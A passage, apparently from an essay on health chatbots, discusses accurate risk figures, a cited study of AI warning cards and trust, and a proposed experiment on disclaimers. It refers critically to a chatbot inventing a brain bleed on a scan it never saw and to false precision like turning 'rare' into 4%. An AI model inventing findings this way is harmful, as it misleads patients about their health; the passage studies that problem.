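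The number has to be correct and relevant to the reader's question. A chatbot that turns "rare" into 4% would make matters worse by sounding precise. In the example above, it would be useful to tell the person that about 1 in 500 people who get this warning have the illness, what to do, and which changes would make the situation urgent.

General warnings about AI have mixed effects. In an experiment with 500 people, *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) compared a standard disclaimer with a series of cards explaining the risks of using language models. The cards moderately reduced trust in chatbots for health information, and did so more when they were specifically about health. Overall, they didn't make people more confident about when to rely on a chatbot, though confidence rose among people who knew more about AI and fell among those who least enjoyed thinking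 problems through. A general warning applies equally to every answer, so it doesn't help readers tell which ones are invented.

A more specific warning would state that nothing supports this particular answer. No published experiment seems to have tested this. Researchers could show three groups different versions of the answer about the brother's scan: one reporting the bleed, one reporting it with a note that the chatbot has no access to the scan, and one saying only that it has no access. They could then ask each group how likely a bleed is and what the brother should do. If the second group still gave higher estimates than the third, the note would not have fully undone the effect of the invented bleed.
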